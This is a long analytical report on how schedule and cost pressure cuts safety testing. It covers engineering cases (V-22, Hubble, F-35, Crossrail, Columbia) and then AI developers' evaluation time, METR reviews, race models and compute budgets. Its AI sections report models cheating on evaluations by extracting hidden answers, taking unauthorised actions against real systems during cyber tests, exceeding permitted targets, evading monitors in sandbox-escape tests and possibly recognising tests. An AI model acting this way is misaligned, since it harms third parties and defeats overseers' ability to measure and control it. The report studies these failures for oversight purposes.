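The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. Its development flight tests began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule. GAO found that managers reorganised the tests many times because of cost and schedule pressure. They cut the planned flight-control tests from 103 conditions to 49, and crews flew only 33 of those. The other 16 involved a heavily loaded aircraft at low speeds.

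In April 2000 an Osprey crashed during a night exercise at Marana, Arizona, killing 19 Marines. It had been descending quickly at low forward speed. In those conditions a rotor can sink into its own downwash and lose lift, which pilots call vortex ring state. On the Osprey this can happen to only one rotor, which makes the aircraft roll over. The cancelled tests had included an investigation of vortex ring state.

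The Panel to Review the V-22 Program, four experts appointed by the US defence secretary, found that before the Marana accident test pilots had tried only ten combinations of low speed and rapid descent, and had descended no faster than 1,700 feet per minute. The aircraft at Marana was descending at more than 2,000 feet per minute when it lost control. After the crash, test pilots deliberately entered vortex ring state seven times, at between 2,600 and 3,900 feet per minute. They found that the Osprey gave less warning than most helicopters do.

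More testing would probably have given pilots better warnings, but it might not have prevented the crash. The pilot had exceeded a published descent limit of 800 feet per minute. The flight manual wrongly listed that limit under "settling with power", a different problem from the "power settling" that vortex ring state causes. The Army and the Navy use the two terms with opposite meanings. Schedule pressure was also not the only reason for the gap in testing. The Navy's aviation command stopped testing faster descents partly because the team running the next round of trials told it that the limit was acceptable.

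A second Osprey crashed in North Carolina that December, killing four Marines. A hydraulic line failed, and a software flaw made the aircraft uncontrollable when the pilots reset the flight controls. Engineers had checked such failures only by analysis, not by running the software in a test rig. The cancelled flight tests would not have revealed the flaw.

The V-22's managers weakened the tests in several ways besides cancelling them.

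| Method | Example from the V-22 |
|---|---|
| Cancel | Cut the flight-control tests from 103 conditions to 49 |
| Postpone | Left tests of unsafe combinations of height and speed until after the main operational trials |
| Simulate | Proposed more simulator sessions, although the simulator could not reproduce the loss of control |
| Waive | Asked for 21 exemptions before the operational trials, including from flying in icy conditions |
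| Change the standard | Raised the permitted distance for a short take-off from 500 feet to 3,000 |

Some of these changes may have been justified, since planners can discover that a requirement was unrealistic. Only the cancelled and postponed tests would show up as less time spent testing, so a team can keep every planned day of testing and still learn much less from it.

The accident record is also less damning than the two crashes suggest. According to the panel, the V-22 had 77 major accidents per 100,000 flight hours before entering service. At the same stage, the F-14A fighter had 79, the F/A-18 61 and the F-16A 50. Each rate is based on only two or three accidents, so the differences mean little. More people died in the V-22 accidents than in all the others, partly because the V-22 carries troops.

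The military grounded the aircraft after the second crash and postponed the decision on full production. The panel recommended more testing and a protected reserve of money, which the programme had lacked. Test flights resumed in May 2002, with rapid descents among the first priorities. This time each block of tests could begin only after the previous one was complete.

### The Hubble mirror

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and soon found that it could not focus properly. Its main mirror was too flat near the edge. NASA's *Hubble's Mirror Flaw* puts the error at ten times the permitted amount and attributes it to a null corrector, a testing device that the mirror's makers had set up wrongly. They used the device to guide the polishing, so they polished the mirror very precisely into the wrong shape.

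According to Rodney, in *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*, the makers had three null correctors, and investigators traced the fault to the assembly of one of them. Checks with the other two had shown signs of a problem, but the makers dismissed the results because they thought the faulty device was the most accurate. Nobody then tested the complete telescope end to end by sending light through it and examining the image.

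NASA's official inquiry, *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), found that worries about cost and schedule had discouraged independent tests while the makers were polishing the mirror, around 1980 and 1981. A full test at the telescope's designed accuracy would have been very expensive, but the error in the mirror was so large that a cruder, much cheaper test would have revealed it. The telescope produced blurred images for more than three and a half years, until astronauts installed corrective optics in December 1993.

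Schedule pressure explains why Hubble's makers did not run more checks at the time, but not why NASA never ran any later. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 kept the telescope on the ground for more than three years past its planned launch. Once managers have decided that a test is unnecessary, having more time does not lead them to run it unless someone reopens the decision.

### The F-35

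The US military began buying F-35 fighters in 2007, when flight testing had barely begun. Officials expected computer models to catch most of the design flaws, and they wanted to replace ageing aircraft quickly. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of procurement, called the decision "acquisition malpractice". Tests had kept revealing flaws, such as cracks in structural parts, after the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had built aircraft with the same design. The Pentagon's estimates of the retrofit costs passed $1 billion. Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft by the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

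The retrofit bill of more than $1 billion was a small share of a programme that cost hundreds of billions. Waiting for the tests to finish would also have cost money, because the military would have had to keep older fighters flying and pay for an idle factory. Concurrency may therefore have been less wasteful than the retrofit bill makes it look. The bill is also a poor measure of safety, because it leaves out faults that testers missed.

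A later upgrade shows how a customer can come to accept an unfinished product. Lockheed was late with Technology Refresh 3, a set of new computer hardware and software. The Pentagon refused new jets for a year, until July 2024, and then accepted them with reduced software. Defense One (2025) reports that, according to GAO, Lockheed planned to start delivering combat-capable jets with the upgrade in 2026, three years late. Lockheed said it had already completed the hardware and software that its contract required.

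The share of time that the Air Force's version of the F-35 could perform all its missions fell from 54% in 2021 to 36.2% in fiscal 2024 and 28.5% in fiscal 2025. Air Force officials blamed part of the 2025 drop on new jets whose software did not yet support every mission, according to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues*. Across all versions, the share of time that an F-35 could perform at least one mission fell from 67% in 2021 to 44% in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026).

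GAO also asked the Pentagon to track the combined risks and costs of its major exemptions from the aircraft's specifications. In February 2026 the Pentagon cited the cost of a tracking system and replied that it would not set one up until it better understood the benefits. Without such records, each exemption may look minor while the total risk grows.

### Crossrail

Crossrail shows how a small failure can disrupt testing when a schedule has no slack. In October 2017 an electrical connection failed, so engineers could not power the central tunnel, and tests with moving trains started three months late. The National Audit Office found that by early 2018 little time was left for all the tests needed to show that the railway was safe. To keep the opening date, managers began alternating tests with construction.

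Some parts of the testing also became harder to staff. Siemens, which was installing the communications equipment, had planned for about 30 technicians to move from station to station. Because the stations were late, it had to test many of them at once and needed 160 technicians by October 2018. In August it had 88 of the 144 it already needed. Crossrail could pay for more, but few people had the right skills and it could not find them quickly enough.

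Managers had a more realistic estimate of the finish date than the official schedule. In February 2018 the programme director told the sponsors that the schedule was meant "to drive behaviour", and that the contractors' own plans, added together, would end in 2020. Jacobs, the engineering firm the sponsors paid to monitor the project, had reported serious risks to the opening date the month before. The London Assembly's *Derailed* (2019) concludes that the sponsors did too little about these warnings and accepted the builders' assurances.

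The problem built up over several years. The Department for Transport's *Sponsoring a Major Project* (2024) concludes that Crossrail Ltd badly underestimated the work of integrating and testing the railway's systems. The company's progress reports mainly tracked tunnelling and construction, so the railway looked closer to completion than it was. A "can do" culture discouraged junior staff and contractors from raising problems. Outside reviewers missed the problems too. The National Audit Office noted good progress in 2014, and the government's own project experts gave Crossrail fairly good ratings in 2015 and 2017.

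By March 2019 the company had run 116 tests of trains and signals against a target of 270, but it did not open the line without the rest. After it gave up the 2018 date, it hired people with more experience of testing and made a realistic plan. The line opened in May 2022, after trial running and approval by regulators. Crossrail is therefore strong evidence that a fixed date can damage testing, but also that the date may eventually be postponed. Unlike NASA, which was able to launch Hubble with a faulty mirror, the company would have found it difficult to open a half-tested railway, because the trains and signals have to work together and regulators had to approve the result.

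### The Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam from its fuel tank had struck the left wing during the launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report that August also examined NASA's schedule. NASA had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had a screensaver that counted down to the date.

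In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had struck another shuttle's booster. Managers asked engineers to find the cause but let the next two missions, the second of which was Columbia's, fly before the answer was due. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the damaged area, but managers did not pursue the request. The engineers had to rely on a computer tool designed for far smaller pieces of debris. The board concluded that managers were more concerned about how the foam might affect the schedule than about the danger to Columbia.

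After the Columbia accident, investigators recreated the foam strike by firing a similar piece at a wing panel, which made a hole about 40 centimetres across. NASA had never run this test with a piece that large. Schedule pressure was one reason, but foam had also come off on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem.

In the Columbia case, managers postponed the investigation of a warning sign. Unlike in the other cases, nobody shortened a final round of testing, because the shuttle had been flying for more than 20 years. For AI developers, the equivalent warning sign would be an incident during a model's use that staff have not explained by the time the next model is due.

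### Evidence from larger groups of projects

GAO has published yearly assessments of the largest American weapons programmes since 2003, and it regularly identifies programmes that began production before finishing testing. In several editions from 2018 onwards, it also found that programmes that had followed some of its recommended practices, such as testing a complete prototype before settling the design, had smaller cost increases and shorter delays than those that had not. The comparisons covered few programmes, and simpler weapons are probably easier to test early, so early testing may not have caused the whole difference.

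The evidence from software is more directly relevant to AI, but less clear. In *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time and Effort* (2009), Ning Nan and Donald Harter studied projects at a large technology company. Moderate budget pressure was associated with faster and cheaper development, and heavy pressure with slower and more expensive development. They expected the same pattern for schedule pressure but did not find it, and suggested that clients' involvement might have cancelled out the benefits of a tight schedule.

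This is evidence against the idea that any tight deadline harms a project. We can learn little from it about cuts to testing, because Nan and Harter measured time and effort and adjusted their results for differences in quality. If a team had saved time by letting more faults through, that adjustment would have removed much of the effect that matters for safety.

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 102 papers. Most of the better studies found that people under time pressure worked faster but produced lower-quality results. This supports the general mechanism, but many of the studies were short experiments whose participants had less to lose than the managers of a large programme.

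### Delays that testing causes

In 2011 the Pentagon's test office reviewed dozens of delayed weapons programmes to see whether testing makes projects late, as programme managers sometimes claim. It found that problems revealed by testing caused many more of the delays than difficulties in carrying out the tests.

These findings complicate the proposed chain because many programmes took extra time to fix problems rather than ignore bad results to protect a deadline, and because testing can itself cause delays. If late programmes have more trouble with testing, that may be because thorough testing found serious faults and made them late. A comparison between late and punctual programmes therefore has to measure how late each programme was before testing began.

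The review covered only delayed programmes, so its sample would have excluded any programme that met its date by cancelling difficult tests.

Accident inquiries have a different bias, because they begin with a failure. Suppose 100 projects are late and 40 of them cut their testing. Four of those 40 later fail badly, as does one of the 60 that kept their tests. Investigators study the five failures and find cut testing in four of them. They would find the same if only ten of the 100 projects had cut their testing and the same number had failed in each group. But cutting tests was four times as common in the first case, and 10% of the projects that did so failed, compared with 40% in the second.

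Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight. Every complex project leaves out some possible tests, and after a failure the one that would have caught the fault stands out. Audits such as those of Crossrail and the F-35 are less affected by hindsight because they examine projects still under way, but auditors also pay most attention to projects in trouble.

These biases affect estimates of how often late projects cut testing much more than they affect the evidence that some do. GAO had programme documents recording that V-22 managers cut flight-control tests to recover cost and schedule. This is direct evidence that cost and schedule pressure led to less testing, whether or not the missing tests would have prevented the crash. Estimating how often this happens would require records of planned and completed tests from many late projects, including those that turned out well.

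## How much time AI developers give to evaluation

AI developers don't publish their testing schedules, so outsiders cannot compare planned tests with completed ones, as auditors often can for weapons and railways. The public record consists mainly of press reports about a few models released between 2023 and 2025, and what outside evaluators wrote about their own work in 2026.

### From six months to a few days

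OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after its training ended. It spent much less time on GPT-4o, which it launched on 13 May 2024. That July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week was enough to finish the tests but not the best way to do them. A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

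The Wall Street Journal later reported that the testers had nine days and no time to double-check their work, because executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, which opened on 14 May. According to the Journal's sources, a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In the assessment it published that August, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness "medium", a level at which its rules permitted release.

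In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months in the past. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Others complained that OpenAI often tested earlier checkpoints instead of the version it released. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that the checkpoints were basically identical to the released models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, wrote that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time".

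Comparing GPT-4's six months with GPT-4o's one week exaggerates the decline, because OpenAI spent part of the six months improving GPT-4, and the week covered only one set of GPT-4o's tests. Most of the critics were also anonymous. But OpenAI did not deny that testing had become shorter, and disputed only that this made it less thorough.

### What outside evaluators had in 2026

In June, METR (2026) described its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as a minimal set, meant to put a quick upper limit on what the model could do. METR did not find that limit, because the model solved some tasks that had been too hard for every public model METR had evaluated. METR wrote that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

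Extra days alone would have helped METR little, because it needed harder tasks and would have had to build them first. The problem has grown since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, so the model's score depended heavily on which attempts METR counted as cheating. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

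Anthropic gave METR (2026) ten business days with Mythos 5.1, and METR relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR (2026) also had ten business days with Opus 5.5. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested an early snapshot and recorded its observations on 23 September, but did not publish them until 9 November. In October, it gained access to much more internal information for a separate study.

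| Model | METR's summary | Access through an API (a connection for software) | What METR tested | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Length not published | 38 hard software tasks and an open-ended research task | Too little time, too few hard tasks and too little information |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | Final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning | A suite of software tasks | Cheating made the score hard to interpret |
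| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Ten business days, with visible reasoning | A few tasks, including open-ended research | Most of the evidence came from Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Ten business days | Five tasks relevant to AI research | No assessment of alignment |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | An early snapshot | Tasks including a contest to train a small model quickly | Less internal information than METR later received |

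These periods cover one evaluator, which mostly tested whether a model could greatly speed up AI research. Developers' own tests are much broader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, influence campaigns and attempts to trick the model with hidden instructions. It says outside testing was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers. METR had cautioned that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so that agreement is best treated as a brief second opinion.

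### How often developers release models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. METR's summaries of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 appeared only three weeks apart. Frequent releases don't prove that each model gets little testing, because a developer can test several at once:

models in testing at any time = length of testing ÷ time between releases

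Google's rate is about one model every 12 days. If Google tested each model for two weeks, it would usually have one in testing. To give each the six months that GPT-4 had, it would need to test about 15 at a time. A developer can therefore release more often without shortening its tests only if it keeps adding evaluators and computing power.

Developers can also reuse evidence across related models. In its card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic relies on its August risk report for its overall conclusion about misalignment, and notes that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical tests. This is reasonable for a small upgrade, but a series of them could add up to a large change that nobody has assessed as a whole.

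The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that slow human work used to create buffers between releases, when researchers could study a new model and design better tests. He extrapolated the trend in release dates and got roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027. Past release dates are weak evidence for such a forecast, and Hammond himself doubts whether daily releases would make sense. But his point about buffers doesn't depend on the forecast, because even a three-week gap leaves little time to learn from one model's failures before testing the next.

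### Where the deadlines come from

A rival's plans can directly set a model's release date, as Google's conference apparently did for GPT-4o. They also limit how long the model will earn money. Suppose a developer expects a model to earn $600 million, or about $11.5 million a week, in the year before a competitor makes it obsolete. If the competitor's date doesn't move, four more weeks of testing cost the developer about $46 million in sales it can't make up later. The same delay takes a larger share of sales from a model with a shorter life. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 less than five months after releasing it, so a four-week delay would have removed about a fifth of its time on sale.

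Developers face more pressure to release models sooner when customers want more computing power than they have. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its capacity, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Releasing a model that is cheaper to run can relieve such a shortage. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the model's running costs at 40% below those of its predecessor, so each week of delay would have tied up chips that the company could have used for something else.

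High hardware costs give developers a stronger reason to avoid tests during training than to hurry tests before release. A test that interrupts training can leave the chips idle if the developer has no other work ready for them. Once a model is finished, the developer can start another run on the same chips while evaluators work.

Investors rarely set a release date for a particular model, but a company preparing to sell shares has a reason to show growing revenue. Release dates can still change when someone powerful asks. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners first.

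### Competition as a rival explanation

Most of these pressures would exist even if every training run finished on time and on budget. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed why in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more care slows a team down. The winner's system is safe with probability s.

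A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The team in second place can win only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by at least Δ, which gives it a payoff of at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The leader is secure as long as the second figure is at least as large as the first, so the most care it can afford is

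s = Δ ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. To put this in weeks, suppose that full testing takes 12 weeks. With a six-week lead and e at 1, the leader tests for six weeks, exactly as long as its lead. With a two-week lead it tests for two. If e is 0.5, the same leads allow 12 weeks and four weeks. In this model a close race can remove most of the testing from a project that has gone entirely to plan.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that additional teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that better information about capabilities can too. A team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks. This is a problem for companies that want to publish measures of their progress. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI published such a measure so that developers could agree on when to stop and show that their safeguards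 work. Armstrong and colleagues' model includes no such agreements, so it cannot show whether their benefit would outweigh the danger added by sharing the information.

It also has a single race with one winner and no second chances, whereas real developers release models every few weeks and can react to one another. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by continuing whatever the others do. He argues that the danger is great enough to make stopping alone rational, and that when one company stops, it is easier for others to follow. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training in 2026, which fits Irving's view, but both were also reacting to their own incidents.

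Records of planned and actual testing could separate the effect of competition from the effect of overruns.

| Observation | If competition shortens testing | If overruns shorten testing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing planned when the company approves the model | Already short | Long at first, then shorter as the work slips |
| A punctual model with a rival's release close | Short tests | Full tests |
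| A late model with no rival's release close | Full tests | Short tests |
| Small, cheap models in a crowded market | Short tests | Fuller tests than large, late models get |
| A binding pause on all developers | Longer tests | Late models still lose tests if their dates stay fixed |

Suppose that, according to its records, a developer tests models that are on schedule for 20 days when no rival is about to release one, and for 12 days when a rival is. For late models, the figures are 19 and 11 days. Competition would then account for the loss of eight days of testing, and lateness for the loss of one. A dozen releases a year from each company would be a small sample for this comparison, but enough to detect an eight-day difference if it were consistent.

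The two best-known cases fit competition better than late training runs. Reporters attributed the short tests of GPT-4o and o3 to OpenAI's wish to stay ahead of its rivals, and didn't blame a late training run in either case. The two causes could also combine. If a rival's launch made a developer unwilling to delay its own release, a training overrun would leave less time for testing.

### Why testing at the end is not enough

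An AI model acts while its developer is still training and testing it, so it can put people at risk before a final inspection, unlike a bridge that carries no traffic until it opens. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, and OpenAI detected this only after the attack on Hugging Face.

Evaluations can themselves cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Besides missing dangers, rushed evaluators may therefore create them if they set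 up a test carelessly.

Such harm can also go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that a contractor had connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic disclosed three in July after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. It chose this method partly so it could disclose quickly, but the search missed a group of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found the fourth case in August, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

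Some developers have begun to spread their safety work over the whole life of a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before its own staff begin to use a model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), outside evaluators also studied the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month, regardless of when each company planned its next release.

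Testing is also becoming harder. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. Evaluators who could once read a model's plan may have to infer it from a long list of commands.

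Simple statistics show how this increases the work. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of its tasks, and the testers' monitor notices a share q of those cases. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the testers need about

3 ÷ (p × q)

runs in which the monitor finds nothing. If p is one in 1,000 and q is 90%, they need about 3,300 runs. If q falls to 45%, they need about 6,700.

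| Length of each task | Time needed if the monitor notices 90% | Time needed if it notices 45% |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 7 hours | 13 hours |
| One day | 7 days | 13 days |
| One week | 7 weeks | 13 weeks |

The times assume that the testers can run 500 tasks at once. With tasks that last a day, the weaker monitor would take about as long as METR's whole access period for Opus 5.5. More chips would let the testers run more tasks at once, but a week-long task would still take a week. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations the possibility that the company's models recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, repeating the same test would not show how the model behaves in use.

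### What METR made of Anthropic's evidence

Some of the most detailed outside reviews of 2026 appeared long after the models had come into use. In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

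They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages but did neither.

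A safety argument that relies on a model's limited abilities weakens as models become more capable. By 23 September, METR believed that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. After each such step, Anthropic needs better evidence about alignment and safeguards to support the same conclusion.

METR had similar doubts about Anthropic's evidence on automated research. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report's February edition did not adequately support the company's claim that the risk was very low. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the second review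 on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed.

Extensive access to internal data did not remove the uncertainty in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because much of the data had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers can only partly check METR's conclusions. Researchers also have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Until they do, an extra month of evaluation would add less confidence than an extra month of testing railway signals, where engineers know what counts as a pass.

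### Whether testing has become shorter, and whether that makes it worse

At OpenAI, the time between training and release almost certainly fell from 2023 to 2025 and has probably risen since August 2026. OpenAI acknowledged in November that its stricter requirements were slowing releases, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have held back finished models. But repairs, tighter security or longer tests can all slow a release, so the delays don't establish how many more days evaluators get. The public evidence on Google and most other developers is too thin to show a trend.

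The number of days is also a poor measure of how much testing a developer does. Anthropic's main alignment test for Opus 5.5 covers thousands of simulated scenarios, and the company has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents. After the missed case in August, it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years. So OpenAI is right that automation can make tests both faster and more extensive when the work is large and repetitive.

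Evaluation is weaker for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation to check whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement on a problem that OpenAI already knew about. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, cautions that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily solve the problem. Finding out whether the improvement is general requires designing different tests.

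Shorter testing is therefore not always worse. A few days may be enough to repeat established tests on a small upgrade, especially if evaluators have studied its predecessors for months. A model with new abilities probably needs longer, because people have to explore what it can do, write new tests and interpret ambiguous results. Automated testing might not have found in a week the dangerous abilities that GPT-4's testers discovered after two months, because someone has to think of a test before a computer can repeat it.

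## What decides the share of resources that safety gets

Evaluators who have two months before a release still need chips to run tests on and people to design those tests. Developers allocate both when they set budgets, often before anyone knows whether a particular model will be late. Safety work can therefore run short of resources even when every model is on schedule.

### Money, staff and computing power

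Safety work needs money, skilled staff and computing power, and a developer can't easily turn one into another. A developer can save money, borrow it or raise it from investors. Hiring a good safety researcher takes months, and the researcher then has to learn the company's systems. A developer can't save computing power for later, because unused chip-hours are lost, and it is hard to get more at short notice. Gan cites a statement by Anthropic that it procures most of its computing power under multi-year commitments, well before it uses the chips.

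A safety team can therefore have enough money for an experiment but no chips to run it on. Say a developer has reserved a cluster of 50,000 chips for a three-week training run, and the safety team wants 2,000 of them this week to check whether an earlier checkpoint deceives its users. At $3 an hour each, those chips would cost about $1 million for the week, which the team can afford. But the training run needs the whole cluster to finish on time. If cloud companies have no chips free, or the developer doesn't let an unreleased model's weights leave its own secure systems, the team has to wait until the run ends.

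Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, which measures how far extra staff can make up for a lack of chips. If the elasticity is well above 1, a company short of chips can recover much of the loss by adding researchers, who design fewer and better experiments. If it is close to 0, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips. One version of their model gave an elasticity of 2.58, but another, which accounted for experiments growing along with the largest models, gave a figure statistically indistinguishable from 0.

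The study has 27 observations and rough data on research computing, so it can't settle which version is right. For safety research, the answer probably depends on the task. A researcher can design a better test without chips, but studying how deception arises in the largest models requires running them. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects in November, and the benefit probably depended partly on whether it also gave them chips.

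### How fixed contracts magnify a shortfall

A developer can only cut spending that it hasn't already committed. Suppose it has a budget of 100 and owes 80 under fixed contracts for chips, buildings and power. Of the remaining 20, safety gets 4 and other work gets 16. If revenue then falls short by 10, the contracts still cost 80, so the flexible part shrinks from 20 to 10.

| How the developer makes the cut | Safety | Other flexible work |
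|---|---|---|
| No shortfall | 4 | 16 |
| Cut all flexible work by the same proportion | 2 | 8 |
| Keep safety at 4% of the total budget | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Protect safety completely | 4 | 6 |
| Cut safety first | 0 | 10 |

When the cuts are proportional,

cut to safety = shortfall ÷ flexible part of the budget

which is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. Without any fixed contracts, the same shortfall would have cut safety by 10%. With 50 units under contract it would have been 20%. Nobody has to dislike safety work for it to lose half its budget, because the contracts concentrate the whole loss on whatever the developer is still free to change.

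Protecting the safety budget completely would cost the other teams only 2 more units. That is fairly cheap, though a team that has already lost half its budget may disagree. Safety would gain in the same way if revenue came in 10 above plan. The flexible part would grow to 30, and a proportional share would raise safety from 4 to 6.

Which resources safety research loses depends on which ones the developer is short of. Most of the fixed contracts are for computing, so a developer whose customers left would be short of money but would still have the chips. It might then freeze hiring and lay off some safety researchers while giving the rest more computing power than before. It could also rent its spare chips to another company, as SpaceX does, and the safety team would then be competing with that company for them. In a boom, the developer has money to hire, but customers are using the chips.

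### Contracts, bonds and stock listings

The fixed part of the budget is growing quickly at the leading developers. Anthropic's amended filing for its stock-market listing reports $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. By You's estimate, the company was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, so the bill is due to grow by more than 75%.

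Earlier press figures were lower. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $441 billion in its headline, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives its figure in the title, and the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives about $800 billion. The figures probably cover different obligations. Even the smallest is 11 times what Anthropic was spending in a year.

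Anthropic's revenue is less certain than these obligations. Liu reports that it had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July, slightly less than the obligations due in the following year. The company has been growing fast enough to close that gap. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers can leave at any time, and a slowdown in demand would put heavy pressure on its margins. Some contracts may allow Anthropic to cancel or resell capacity, in which case less of its budget is fixed than the total suggests.

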